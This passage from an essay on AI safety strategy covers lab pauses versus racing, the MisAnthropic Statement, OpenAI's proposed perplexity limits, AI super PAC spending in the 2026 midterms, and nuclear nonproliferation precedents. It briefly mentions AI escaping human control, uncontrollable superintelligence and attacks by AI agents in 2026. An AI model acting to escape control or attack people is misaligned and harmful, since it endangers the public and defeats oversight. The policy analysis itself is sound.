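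The company could define the pause to suit how it already organises its work, which is much easier than agreeing on a definition with every competitor. It would then offer to adapt the definition as others joined. Meanwhile, it would keep selling its existing models, and its safety research team would grow. If nobody followed within two months, the company would have lost roughly two months of progress on new models, a real but limited setback.

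Companies can pause for short periods. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its top models in September 2026, which its leaders said came "at a real competitive cost". Anthropic, as noted earlier, delayed a training run by six weeks.

A company could instead promise to stop if its rivals did, but Irving doubts that this would be easier to agree to. The company would have to act on ambiguous evidence about what its rivals were doing and how they would respond, which companies don't usually do. Ending his own pause raises the same difficulty, since somebody has to decide whether a rival's half-hearted slowdown counts as following. A fixed end date and a published list of what counts would help.

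Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, would apply a similar idea to countries. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), he recommends pausing AI research as soon as possible to buy time and show China that the United States is serious, then trying very hard to negotiate a slowdown. He would have research resume only if talks failed and the Chinese government seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as possible without losing the race.

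Irving's proposal answers much of Alexander's case, because Alexander objects to stopping without a plan for what happens if the race goes on, and Irving has one. The proposal is more debatable in the very last stage of the race, when even a two-month trial might give a careless rival time to build something irreversible, and that is a good reason to try it early.

### Who are the good guys?

Buterin objects to the attitude behind Plan C. He compares it with the cruder patriotism of an American technology entrepreneur and finds the two plans functionally almost the same. The argument for both is that powerful AI is dangerous, "we are the good guys", and so we must build it before the bad guys do.

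Buterin argues against Alexander using Alexander's own 2017 essay, *Guided by the Beauty of Our Weapons*, which called logical debate an asymmetric weapon because it works better for people who are right. Violence is a symmetric weapon because it works as well for bad people as for good ones. Racing for a lead looks symmetric too. More chips and faster research help a reckless company as much as a careful one, and every company in the race can tell itself that it is the careful one. In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Buterin suggests acting in ways that would make the world better if everyone acted that way. If everyone adopted Plan C, the result would just be an AI race.

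This is a good test of an attitude, but it doesn't tell a company what to do when others have already failed the test. Carlsmith's point about competitors who would carry on regardless applies here, because a rule that works well when everyone follows it may work badly when only the most scrupulous companies do.

Alexander made much the same reply, quoted at length in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026). He fully supported bargaining and accepted that the safety-minded companies might fail to agree on a pause, but he had never suggested that the better side should give up if bargaining failed. He offered some comparisons, which he admitted were imperfect. He thinks war is evil, but he wouldn't ask good people to desert the Ukrainian army. He would like a world without nuclear weapons, but he doesn't think a country should scrap its own while its enemies keep theirs.

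Pace replies with comparisons in which the better side is dangerous too. In one, drug cartels are arming themselves to overthrow the Mexican government. A group of citizens also arms itself, planning to overthrow the government first, arrest the cartels and then restore democracy. Pace asks whether the government, if it stopped the cartels, should reward the citizens or arrest them as well. In another, a company that works on AI safety switches to building a doomsday device because its staff are more upstanding than its competitor's. Pace asks whether an employee should stay.

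Ukraine's defenders don't put all of humanity at risk by winning, but a careful company that builds a superintelligence it can't control would kill everyone, just as a careless one would. Since Hubinger says Anthropic has no plan for that problem, Pace's comparisons are closer to the facts than the Ukraine one. But the Mexican example depends on a government being able to stop both groups. If a government can do that for AI, it should restrain both Anthropic and OpenAI, as Alexander's Plan A would. Otherwise, a threatened citizen might reasonably prefer that the less dangerous militia win, but only if it really is much less dangerous.

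### What a lead can buy

Plan C requires a lead long enough to be useful. Decker, who takes Alexander's side, argues that if the leading companies paused now, the trailing ones would catch up and companies would turn to riskier strategies. But racing also makes the danger arrive sooner, so a lead adds less time than its length suggests.

Suppose that without a certain careful company, its rivals would build a dangerous AI 24 months from now. If the company joins the race, the extra competition hastens the whole field by two months, so the rivals get there in month 22. The company has a three-month lead. It gets there in month 19 and pauses until month 22 to work on safety. It has three months to spend, but the world has lost two months that it would otherwise have had. The net gain is:

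3 − 2 = 1 month

These figures are illustrative, and nobody has measured how much Anthropic has sped up the field. Carlsmith accepts that the company's researchers played a meaningful part in speeding up AI in the past, for instance through Amodei's work on early GPT models at OpenAI.

A month of the pause could be worth more than an ordinary month, because researchers can study the very capable model itself and perhaps use it to do some of the work. In the example, racing is the better choice if each month of the pause is worth more than two-thirds of an ordinary month. With a one-month lead, it would have to be worth more than two ordinary months.

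A one-month lead may be optimistic. CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, judges that Anthropic is on course to have less than a month of lead to use. If racing had lost two months, the net loss would be more than a month. CA23 infers from Anthropic's behaviour that the company means to race to the most capable AI it thinks it can control, use its lead for safety research, and then move on to far more powerful systems and gamble on a pivotal act.

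CA23 argues that this strategy is deeply flawed but acknowledges some points in its favor. Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices, its models misbehave less in everyday ways than OpenAI's do, and its commercial success gives it a great deal of influence over policy. CA23 also says that few people have laid out any complete plan for making humanity permanently safe from AI, and that Anthropic's might be the best one if the risk of AI pursuing the wrong goals turned out to be negligible, though Hubinger and Marks clearly don't think it is.

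If OpenAI joined Anthropic in a pause, the time they gained would depend on their lead over the most advanced developer that refused to join. That lead could be longer than Anthropic's own, but some people would still think it too short. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and that the American lead over China is nowhere near that long. Leads may also shrink quickly. If the computing power needed to match a model falls 60-fold a year, as MIRI's governance team thought possible, a rival could match the leader's model after three months with about 36% of the computing power the leader used.

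Anthropic's own offers to slow down have been small. In his second essay, Amodei promised that the company would wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. He called this an experiment and a first small step. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the company to someone driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who offers to slow down to 85. He supposes, optimistically in his view, that after AI systems take over the work of improving AI, they would need six more generations to become extremely dangerous. Six 14-day waits would then delay that point by 84 days, or less if other research continued during the waits.

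A company can have most of the advantages that Amodei and Carlsmith describe without being first. It needs models near the frontier to study dangerous behaviour and enough standing to influence competitors, but a close second could have both. Only the plan to use up a lead requires having one, and that part of the case has the weakest quantitative support. Staying close behind may be hard in a business where the best model attracts the most revenue. Still, the evidence for having careful companies near the frontier is stronger than the evidence for having them speed up to lead it.

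### The MisAnthropic Statement

The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit that campaigns about catastrophic risks from AI, published *The MisAnthropic Statement* on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. The statement accuses Anthropic of racing to be the first to build self-improving AI while warning that such AI could concentrate power and escape human control. It says the company uses its reputation for safety to court investors, employees and the public, despite weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for self-serving regulation. It concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company" and calls on people to reject its attempt to amass power "in the name of the greater good".

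The signatories are an unusual mixture. *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (Constantin, 2026) lists the psychologist Steven Pinker, the Nobel-winning economist Oliver Hart, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig. Hugging Face co-founder Thomas Wolf also signed, as did Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement that wants AI built as fast as possible. Other signatories include Soares, Irving and the philosopher Jeff McMahan.

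The centre made three specific charges, according to Constantin:

- Anthropic warns about self-improving AI but presents it to investors as one of its main advantages.
- In February 2026 it removed from its Responsible Scaling Policy the promises to pause even if others didn't.
- It lobbied to weaken AI safety bills.

The second charge applies most directly to Plan C. A company that plans to use its lead to work on safety must be willing to stop while others continue, and Anthropic withdrew a promise to do that.

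The evidence on lobbying is more mixed. Anthropic's draft AI bill leaked in the autumn of 2026. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) judges it stronger than a rival bill in Congress in some ways and weaker in others. He isn't sure it would have been better than no federal law, because it would have overridden so much state law. He thinks Anthropic can be the best of the available companies and still not be good enough.

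Amodei had rejected one of these complaints before the centre made it. In September he wrote that Anthropic had kept arguing for regulation even when people accused it of hype or of trying to capture its regulators. His second essay, published twelve days after the statement, offers a fuller reply. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists Amodei's five proposed principles for legislation: risk assessments, outside testing and auditing, evaluators who work inside companies with access like an employee's, a speed limit on self-improving AI, and a slower pace at the frontier. Amodei still thinks pausing is "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely.

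This answers the claim that Anthropic wants no outside restraint, because a law with embedded evaluators would restrain it too. But Amodei leaves Anthropic to judge when it should stop, and critics have long doubted its judgement of itself. Ben Thompson of the technology newsletter Stratechery argues in *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* (2026) that the company's belief in its own commitment to safety gives it licence to pursue its business aggressively and even to challenge the US government. Karpf points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Anthropic is calling for a slower race while winning it, and that it boasts to investors of a potential $30 trillion market. A slower race would benefit whoever is ahead, whether or not that is why Amodei wants one.

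The statement has its own weaknesses. Verdon and Soares agree that Anthropic shouldn't be trusted with so much power, but they disagree completely about whether anyone should slow down, so the coalition can't agree on what should replace Anthropic's strategy. The statement also singles out the company that talks most about the danger. It is fair to hold a company to its own claims, but rivals might conclude that they are safer not making such claims.

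### Agreeing on a limit together

If the leading companies all stopped at the same point, none of them would need a lead to stop safely. OpenAI has made the most detailed public proposal of this kind. On 22 November 2026 its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for industry-wide limits on AI models (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). Sam Altman and Greg Brockman took up the idea on 30 November. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they want companies to agree on a series of limits, with safeguards in place before any company passes each one.

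Pachocki's measure is perplexity. Companies train a model to predict the next fragment of a text before they teach it to follow instructions or solve problems, and perplexity measures how uncertain those predictions are. At a perplexity of 2, the predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice between two equally likely fragments. Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, and a lower loss means better predictions.

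The Rupture Brief gives some of OpenAI's figures for loss, measured on private computer code that the company keeps out of training. GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, had a loss of about 0.99. OpenAI's models began solving open problems in mathematics when the loss reached about 0.76. Assuming natural logarithms, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.1. Under Pachocki's plan, companies wouldn't cross a first limit until their methods for monitoring AI behaviour had reached a concrete milestone.

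One advantage of the measure is that a company can calculate it soon after the first stage of training, before it has turned the model into an agent that can break into anything. But Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, raised two serious problems in a response on 4 December. Each company tests its models on its own private code, so a loss of 0.76 at OpenAI and 0.76 at Anthropic may mean quite different things. The measure also leaves out everything a model learns later. In reinforcement learning, for example, developers reward a model for outputs that score well, which can make it far more capable without improving its original predictions.

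Kaplan published figures for two OpenAI models to show the size of this gap. GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of capability. A limit on loss alone would not distinguish between them. Kaplan warned that such a limit would also push companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, which "may be a more dangerous path".

These are reasons to improve the measure, and companies could combine it with tests of finished models. Enforcement is harder, and neither OpenAI essay names an outside body to check the scores. A company that suspected its rivals of cheating would start racing again, and one that cheated successfully would gain the lead that the agreement was supposed to make unnecessary. The companies might also need the government's permission, since American competition law restricts agreements between rivals to limit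 what they produce.

Kaplan's response includes outside checks, such as evaluators who work inside the companies. They could test every company's models on the same hidden code, without any company having to show its own code to a competitor. METR's visit to OpenAI suggests this is practical, but an agreement would be much less useful if a company under suspicion could refuse to let inspectors in.

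## Does seeking political power provoke a backlash that defeats its purpose?

Companies could more easily trust an agreement to slow down if a law required them all to admit inspectors, but somebody would have to get that law passed. Campaigners for AI safety have raised money, helped sympathetic people into government jobs and, in 2026, spent tens of millions of dollars on elections. Richard Ngo, then working at OpenAI, had warned in *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* (2024) that efforts like these provoke resistance however good the motives behind them.

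### Why people resist power-seekers

Ngo argues that the AI safety community is structurally power-seeking. It raises a lot of money, gains influence inside governments and companies, tries to shape the values of AI systems, favours people who worry about AI for jobs and grants, keeps research secret, and recruits students. He doesn't accuse the people involved of selfishness, and he accepts that nobody gets anything done without some of this. But he thinks the community does more of it than most advocacy groups.

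He suggests several reasons. Many of the movement's members judge actions by their consequences, and power helps achieve almost any outcome. They also feel that time is short and that the rest of the world will act too late, so they think somebody needs a central plan. And because the movement is young and the danger abstract, it has relied on a like-minded elite more than older movements such as environmentalism have.

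Outsiders can't see motives, and people who want power for its own sake also offer noble reasons. Ngo thinks the public therefore sensibly discounts the reasons and looks at who would gain power. He had already seen journalists treat AI safety as a conspiracy, critics attack its billionaire funders, and AI ethics researchers ask whose values the systems would have. A movement for open-source AI had grown partly in opposition to AI safety. He warns against exaggerating the harm from bad publicity, since avoiding it is often worse than putting up with it. But the damage accumulates, and both sides find it harder to think clearly once they see each other as enemies.

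He also expected the contests to become harsher. In 2024 few people were fighting over AI because few thought controlling it was an important kind of power. As more people came to think so, those who are extremely good at winning power struggles would join in, and any plan that depended on beating them would become riskier.

One of his remedies is legitimacy, since campaigners look less like power-seekers when they inform the public or build safeguards against anyone gaining too much power. Another is to care less about whether officials already worry about AI and more about whether they are competent, because competent people will respond sensibly once the danger is obvious.

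After publication, he added a third remedy that he thought might be the most important in practice. He argued that people should stop believing it is their job to "ensure" that AI goes well. Anyone who believes that will want to control other people, because they might spoil the plan. When those people resist, the plan will seem less likely to work and more control will seem necessary. He would rather campaigners made contributions that help if the wider world cooperates.

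In the discussion under the post, he suggested as a rough rule that a proposal should be useless in perhaps a fifth of the situations its author fears, or leave a fifth of the work to others, because pursuing the last fifth provokes far more resistance than the rest. If the benefit shrinks in proportion, the smaller proposal is better whenever it raises the chance of adoption by more than a quarter, say from 20% to above 25%. The rule works badly for a danger that kills everyone unless the work is done completely, and some of Ngo's readers see superintelligence this way.

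### What his critics said

Several readers objected that Ngo worked at OpenAI, which was seeking far more power than any campaign group and would benefit if campaigners became less ambitious. He hadn't mentioned his job in the post, and added a disclosure after they complained. He replied that everyone already expects companies to seek power and distrusts them for it. He has since left OpenAI, and he now says that the most important lesson of the past decade is how AI companies came to capture "AI safety". His later view makes it hard to dismiss the post as advice meant to serve his employer, but it also suggests that campaigners who cooperate too readily may avoid a backlash and still lose.

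Others doubted Ngo's comparison between AI safety and other movements. Some environmentalists want to reorganise whole economies, and Ngo gave no measurement showing that AI safety seeks more power than they do. One reader pointed out that polluters would have fought laws against pollution however modest the campaigners were, because those laws impose costs on them. This seems right, and it limits how much Ngo's remedies can achieve. A company that expects a safety law to delay its next model has a reason to oppose the law even if it trusts everyone who wrote it.

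People who expect superintelligence soon thought the remedies too weak. If only a few years remain, there may not be time to wait for competent officials to notice the danger, and one critic thought that only people with a rare combination of views and abilities would do what was necessary. Ngo answered that belief in imminent doom tends to make people overrate plans that involve seeking power. The critic still thought some power necessary, but wanted it to come with limits on its use. That is a better position than simply trusting the right people or refusing all power, although opponents might still not believe in the limits.

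A later review under the post scored it zero for relevance. The reviewer argued that in the American electoral system the parties will divide over any issue voters care about, and that campaigners can do little to stop them. Campaigners need public attention to pass laws, but that attention also makes AI a partisan issue.

### The fellows in Washington

Ngo's mention of journalists probably refers to a controversy that began in October 2023, when Politico reported that the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit, was paying AI specialists to work in congressional offices and federal agencies. Most of Horizon's money came from Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, whose main donors were the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Critics said the network was diverting Washington's attention from present harms, such as biased software, to speculative catastrophes.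 They also noted Open Philanthropy's ties to OpenAI and Anthropic, and suspected that the licensing rules some of its grantees favoured would protect those companies from competition.

Horizon replied that its fellows held a range of views and that it didn't direct their work. Open Philanthropy stressed that Horizon was independent and rejected the idea that it was serving the companies' interests. Outside groups have paid for congressional fellows for decades. That December, Politico reported that Google, Microsoft and OpenAI were also helping to pay for some.

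The episode fits Ngo's account of how people judge power. Critics gave little weight to the funder's stated motives and looked at whose salaries it paid. But the criticism didn't stop the policies. At the end of that October, President Biden signed an executive order that made developers of the largest models report their safety tests to the government. Donald Trump revoked it on his first day back in office in January 2025, after the Republican platform had promised to repeal it. Safety advocates lost that rule because the government changed, which supports the reviewer's point about parties at least as much as Ngo's point about power-seeking.

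### Two networks and a primary in New York

The November 2026 midterm elections were a much larger test. Most of the money went through super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates.

Leading the Future, the network that wants light regulation, started in August 2025 with about $100 million. It wants a single national rulebook that overrides state laws. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave it $25 million, as much as the Brockmans gave together. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) explains that the network copied Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that built up a huge fund, punished candidates who wanted regulation and rewarded friendly ones in both parties.

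Public First appeared a few months later to oppose it, with one super PAC for Democrats and another for Republicans. Anthropic gave its $40 million to the network's nonprofit arm, and Dario Amodei gave the network $1 million of his own.

Their biggest fight was over the Democratic primary in New York's 12th congressional district in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a state assembly member who had co-written the RAISE Act, New York's AI safety law. Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher.

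Leading the Future defeated Bores, its chosen target, but got very little for its money, because the winner, Lasher, had himself co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supported a moratorium on new data centres. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) adds that Bores was polling in single digits before the attacks, which made him nationally known. The two networks together spent some $23 million on a contest between two supporters of AI regulation, and the safety side lost despite outspending its opponents by almost two to one.

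The attack on Bores also provoked the kind of resistance Ngo describes, but against the industry. Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, report that Greg Brockman withdrew a further $25 million after protests from OpenAI's staff. A representative of Ron Conway, another large donor, said Conway regretted giving anything. Leading the Future received no new donations in the third quarter, while employees of AI companies gave money to groups that opposed it. Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics clearly wasn't working.

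### What happened in November

Sledge found that by late October, only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to competitive general-election races. The table shows the main groups' results as Gage recorded them three days after the vote. Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together were newer groups that mostly attacked candidates close to the industry.

| Group | People behind it | General-election results |
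|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Andreessen, Horowitz, the Brockmans | Lost its competitive races in South Carolina, Montana and North Carolina; won in safe seats and in Florida's 25th district |
| Public First | Anthropic, Amodei, Anthropic researchers | Its Democrats won; most of its Republicans lost |
| Guardrails Alliance | AI-industry employees, teachers' unions | All five candidates it opposed lost |
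| Tomorrow Together | Rob Flaherty, who worked on Kamala Harris's 2024 campaign, and Karthik Ganapathy | All six candidates it opposed lost |

Gage names nine candidates whom Public First backed, and five of them won, about as many as expected by chance. The "11 for 11" record of the two newer groups looks more striking, but it covers only ten candidates because both groups opposed Jon Husted, the Republican senator from Ohio.

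A group can improve such a record by backing candidates who would have won anyway. Fairshake boasted of backing the winner in 86 of 93 races. White (2026) found in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that Fairshake had won all 74 races in which its candidate was the clear or likely favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

### Why the totals differ

Even the amounts are uncertain. Gage gives $72.3 million for all AI-focused super PACs, with $27.9 million from the industry's side and $44.4 million from groups that want stronger rules. Stan gives $79 million, and Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) gives more than $180 million.

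The largest figure covers donations from companies and rich individuals, including gifts to nonprofits that keep their donors secret, while the other two cover spending on candidates. A group can also keep some of what it raises, as Leading the Future did, finishing with just over $20 million in the bank.

Political groups can also announce more money than they have received. In April, Leading the Future said that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Two months later, Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) put the group's fundraising at more than $75 million. Unpaid pledges might explain some of that gap, and Brockman's change of mind shows that a donor can withdraw a pledge.

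Gage's total comes from a tracker run by the publication Transformer, and Stan's from one run by the independent researcher Molly White. Both trackers use Federal Election Commission filings, but each chooses which committees to follow. Transformer's tracker covers only federal elections, according to *About This Tracker*, so it leaves out Leading the Future's support for a candidate for governor of Florida. Late filings cause further differences. For the Senate race in South Carolina, where Leading the Future backed the Republican Darline Graham, published figures range from $3.2 million to $4.8 million.

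By Gage's figures, the groups that wanted stronger rules outspent the industry's groups by about 60%. Much of the money was on the winning side, so it would be wrong to describe the election as a victory of ordinary voters over AI money.

### Did the money change anything?

In *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*, Franzen (2026) reports that Democrats took both houses of Congress and won in states that Republicans had relied on for decades. Most of the candidates the newer groups attacked were Republicans, many of whom would have lost even without the attacks.

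Public First is a useful comparison because it spent money on candidates from both parties for the same cause. All four Democrats on Gage's list won, but only one of the five Republicans did, Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska. In Florida's 25th district, Public First supported the Republican and Leading the Future supported the Democrat, and the Democrat won. A candidate's party predicted the result much better than which side of the AI debate had paid for the advertising.

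A few results fit this pattern less well. Guardrails Alliance also opposed Jimmy Gomez, a Democrat in Los Angeles, and he lost in a good year for Democrats. In North Carolina's 1st district, *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reports that Leading the Future spent $509,000 helping the Republican Laurie Buckhout through her primary, and that Guardrails Alliance then spent $612,000 against her. She lost to the sitting Democrat. The attacks may have mattered, but nobody knows how she would have done without them. In Ohio, Husted lost despite more than $64 million in help from the cryptocurrency industry.

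To measure the money's effect, researchers would need to compare similar voters who did and didn't see the advertisements. The political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman reviewed dozens of such experiments in 2018 and estimated that campaign contact and advertising in American general elections change almost nobody's choice of candidate. They found more persuasion in primaries, where voters can't choose by party. AI money was also a small share of the total. Semblen's *The 2026 midterms, analyzed* (2026) puts outside spending on House and Senate races at $3.69 billion, and Gage's $72.3 million is about 2% of that.

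Super PACs can gain influence without changing who wins. A member of Congress may vote the way a generous supporter wants, or avoid a subject for fear of attack. But Axios saw no sign that the New York primary would frighten other politicians away from AI safety, and by October Leading the Future was giving $200,000 to help a co-sponsor of the AI Kill Switch Act.

### What voters were angry about

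In an NBC exit poll that Gage cites, 56% of voters said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their choice, a large share for a subject that hardly featured in earlier elections. But Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) point out in *AISN #85* that more voters named government corruption, the cost of living and the war with Iran, and they consider it unclear how much AI affected the results.

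The poll also combined two subjects that voters may not connect. Voters opposed data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026) quotes a Semafor report that Democrats in more than 130 federal and governors' races ran advertisements against technology companies or data centres. Residents who vote to stop a data centre may be worried about electricity bills, water or noise, and their vote does not make any AI model safer. Safety campaigners therefore can't count all this opposition as support for their own programme.

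The super PACs' advertisements are even weaker evidence of what voters thought of AI policy. A Leading the Future committee spent about $372,000 on an advertisement that called the Texas Republican Chris Gober a "MAGA warrior" and never explicitly mentioned AI, according to The Texas Tribune (2026). Another of its committees told voters in Utah that the Democrat Ben McAdams had "fought back against MAGA". *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) examined more than 300 online campaigns and found both messages. A candidate who wins on such a message has no mandate on AI, whichever side paid for it.

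Older polls measured opinions on regulation directly. In a Pew Research Center survey of August 2024, 58% of American adults worried that the government wouldn't go far enough in regulating AI, and 21% that it would go too far. About 59% had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly, but 62% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate it effectively. Gallup found in spring 2025 that 80% wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if the rules slowed development. These polls predate the attacks by AI agents in the summer of 2026, which probably hurt the companies' reputation.

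### Who gets the backlash?

Ngo was right that the contests would become harsher, and events in 2026 suggest he was also right about how people respond to a group that tries to buy influence. But the group that suffered most, Leading the Future, wanted less regulation. Voters didn't visibly punish candidates for supporting AI safety, and demand for rules already existed. The case that AI safety campaigners defeat their purpose by seeking political power is therefore weak so far, at least when they seek that power for a public body.

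The case that political spending provokes a backlash is stronger when the money comes from an AI company. Campaign Legal Center groups Anthropic and OpenAI together as "Big AI", even though they finance opposite sides, and criticises both for trying to buy political influence. White told WYSU (2026) that the fight between the networks "really mirrors the corporate competition" between the two companies. The MisAnthropic Statement, released two weeks after the election, showed that even people who share Anthropic's fears can see its politics as a bid for power.

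Safety campaigners who take that money can answer the industry's attacks, as Bores's supporters did, but they also give opponents a reason to treat a safety law as one company's attempt to hurt another. Public First could reduce this risk by raising more of its money elsewhere and supporting rules that would bind Anthropic as strictly as its competitors. Its attempt to win over both parties is harder to fix, because most of the Republicans it backed lost, and Hashim and Irwin expect Leading the Future to return in 2028 with a much more partisan plan.

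## What does nuclear nonproliferation show?

Most of the public bodies that AI safety campaigners want don't exist yet, so nobody knows how they would behave. Nuclear institutions have a record going back to 1946. Governments have proposed or tried arrangements ranging from a world authority that would own uranium mines to inspectors who need the host country's permission. Both supporters and critics of an international AI agency cite the results.

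### An authority that would own the mines

In January 1946, five months after the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, the US State Department set up a committee to work out how the world could control atomic energy. Its advisers included J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had run the laboratory that designed the bomb. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) concluded that inspections alone would fail, because a plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs. Inspectors would have to guess what the owners of many legal plants intended.

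The Acheson-Lilienthal Report proposed that an international Atomic Development Authority own the world's uranium and run every dangerous plant, leaving countries only safer work such as research with small reactors. Anyone else who built an enrichment plant would be breaking the rules whatever the motive, which would make cheating much easier to recognise. The Authority would spread its plants among many countries, so a government that seized those on its own soil would alarm the others and gain little. It would also do its own research, because its staff couldn't police a technology that others understood better, an argument similar to one Anthropic now makes about AI.

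The proposal became known as the Acheson-Lilienthal report, after two of the officials responsible. President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present a version of it to the United Nations that June, and Baruch added penalties for violations. *Evatt to Chifley and Makin*, a cable home from the Australian minister Evatt, reproduces Baruch's list of offences, which ranged from possessing a bomb illegally to wilfully interfering with the authority's work. Any of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council can veto its decisions, but Baruch did not want the veto to protect a country that broke the atomic rules.

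Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, countered with a proposal to ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones, as the US ambassador in Moscow reported by telegram (Smith, 1946). Under Baruch's plan, the United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working, but Gromyko wanted it to disarm first.

Nuremberg Media's *Andrei Gromyko Flatly Rejects Baruch Plan at United Nations* (2021) emphasises the voting rules. The new authority would decide by majority vote, and in 1946 the United States could count on a majority. Without a veto, the Soviet Union would have depended on its main rival's restraint. It would also have had to admit foreign inspectors and stop its own bomb project while the Americans kept their bombs and the knowledge of how to make more. The United States tested two more bombs in the Pacific that July, which probably made agreement harder.

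A better draft of the Baruch Plan might also have failed. The University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* introduces Soviet documents suggesting that Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, followed the talks closely but did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or even desirable. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. The American position was reasonable, because a country that disarms first can't yet check whether others are cheating. But a plan that preserves one side's advantage until the last step requires the other side to trust that country, and these two governments didn't trust each other.

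### Selling reactors and judging them

The US Atomic Energy Commission took over the American bomb programme in January 1947. In 1954 Congress also gave it the jobs of encouraging private companies to build nuclear power stations and deciding whether those stations were safe.

The two jobs soon conflicted. In 1956 a group of companies wanted to build an experimental reactor at Lagoona Beach, between Detroit and Toledo. The commission's safety advisers wrote that they didn't have enough information to be sure it could run there without endangering the public. The commission kept their letter from the public and issued a construction permit anyway. Trade unions sued, and in 1961 the Supreme Court sided with the commission. In October 1966 some of the reactor's fuel melted, though nobody was hurt.

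A larger dispute began around 1970. Power stations had grown quickly, and their safety now depended on pumps that would flood an overheating reactor with water. In small-scale tests in Idaho, the water escaped before it reached the simulated core. The commission issued interim rules and held hearings that began in January 1972 and lasted more than a year. Several of its own experts testified that they doubted the rules. Critics also complained that Milton Shaw, who ran reactor development, favoured a new type of reactor over safety research on the ones companies were already building.

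The commission's officials could have done all this without acting in bad faith. The commission had a budget and powerful supporters in Congress because nuclear power was growing, and officials with a growth target see safety questions as delays. They also controlled much of the research that could have shown whether they were wrong. In 1974 Congress abolished the commission, giving responsibility for safety to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission and responsibility for development to a separate agency.

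The split helped, but after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, a presidential commission found that the old promotional philosophy still influenced the new regulator. By 2024 Congress was worried about the opposite fault, and told the regulator to work efficiently and not to limit nuclear power unnecessarily. A frontier AI company that tests its own models has both of the Atomic Energy Commission's old jobs, promoting a technology and overseeing its safety, and it also has a profit motive.

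### How inspectors check a country

The founders of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) deliberately gave it the job of both promoting and policing nuclear technology, so that countries would accept inspectors in return for technology. Its statute, in force since 1957, requires it to spread the benefits of atomic energy and to ensure, so far as it can, that nobody uses its help for military purposes.

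Political scientists disagree about whether that trade encouraged the spread of nuclear weapons. Matthew Fuhrmann reported in 2009 that countries that received help with peaceful nuclear technology were more likely to start weapons programmes. Nicholas Miller argued in 2017 that countries with nuclear power programmes rarely build bombs, partly because the programmes make these countries easier to monitor and more vulnerable to sanctions.

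The agency calls its checks "safeguards". In a country that has promised not to build nuclear weapons, they work like this:

1. The government declares all its nuclear material and gives the agency the designs of its plants.
2. Operators keep accounts of the material that enters and leaves.
3. Inspectors weigh and sample it, seal containers and install cameras.
4. The agency compares the accounts with its own measurements.
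5. If something is wrong, the director general tells the Board of Governors, on which 35 countries sit. The Board can find the country in non-compliance and report it to the Security Council.

The comparison in the fourth step is simple bookkeeping:

missing material = opening stock + arrivals − departures − closing stock

The International Atomic Energy Agency looks for losses of a "significant quantity", roughly what a country would need for a first bomb. This is 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of the explosive isotope uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Measurement error makes such losses harder to detect in big plants. If a plant handled 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and measured it to within 1%, the error could be 80 kg, enough for ten bombs. Inspectors therefore rely on cameras and seals as well as the plant's accounts of its nuclear material.

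The International Atomic Energy Agency can stop its own assistance to a country and suspend the country's membership. It can't impose sanctions or force its way into a building, so any stronger response to a violation is up to governments.

### Iraq, missed and then right

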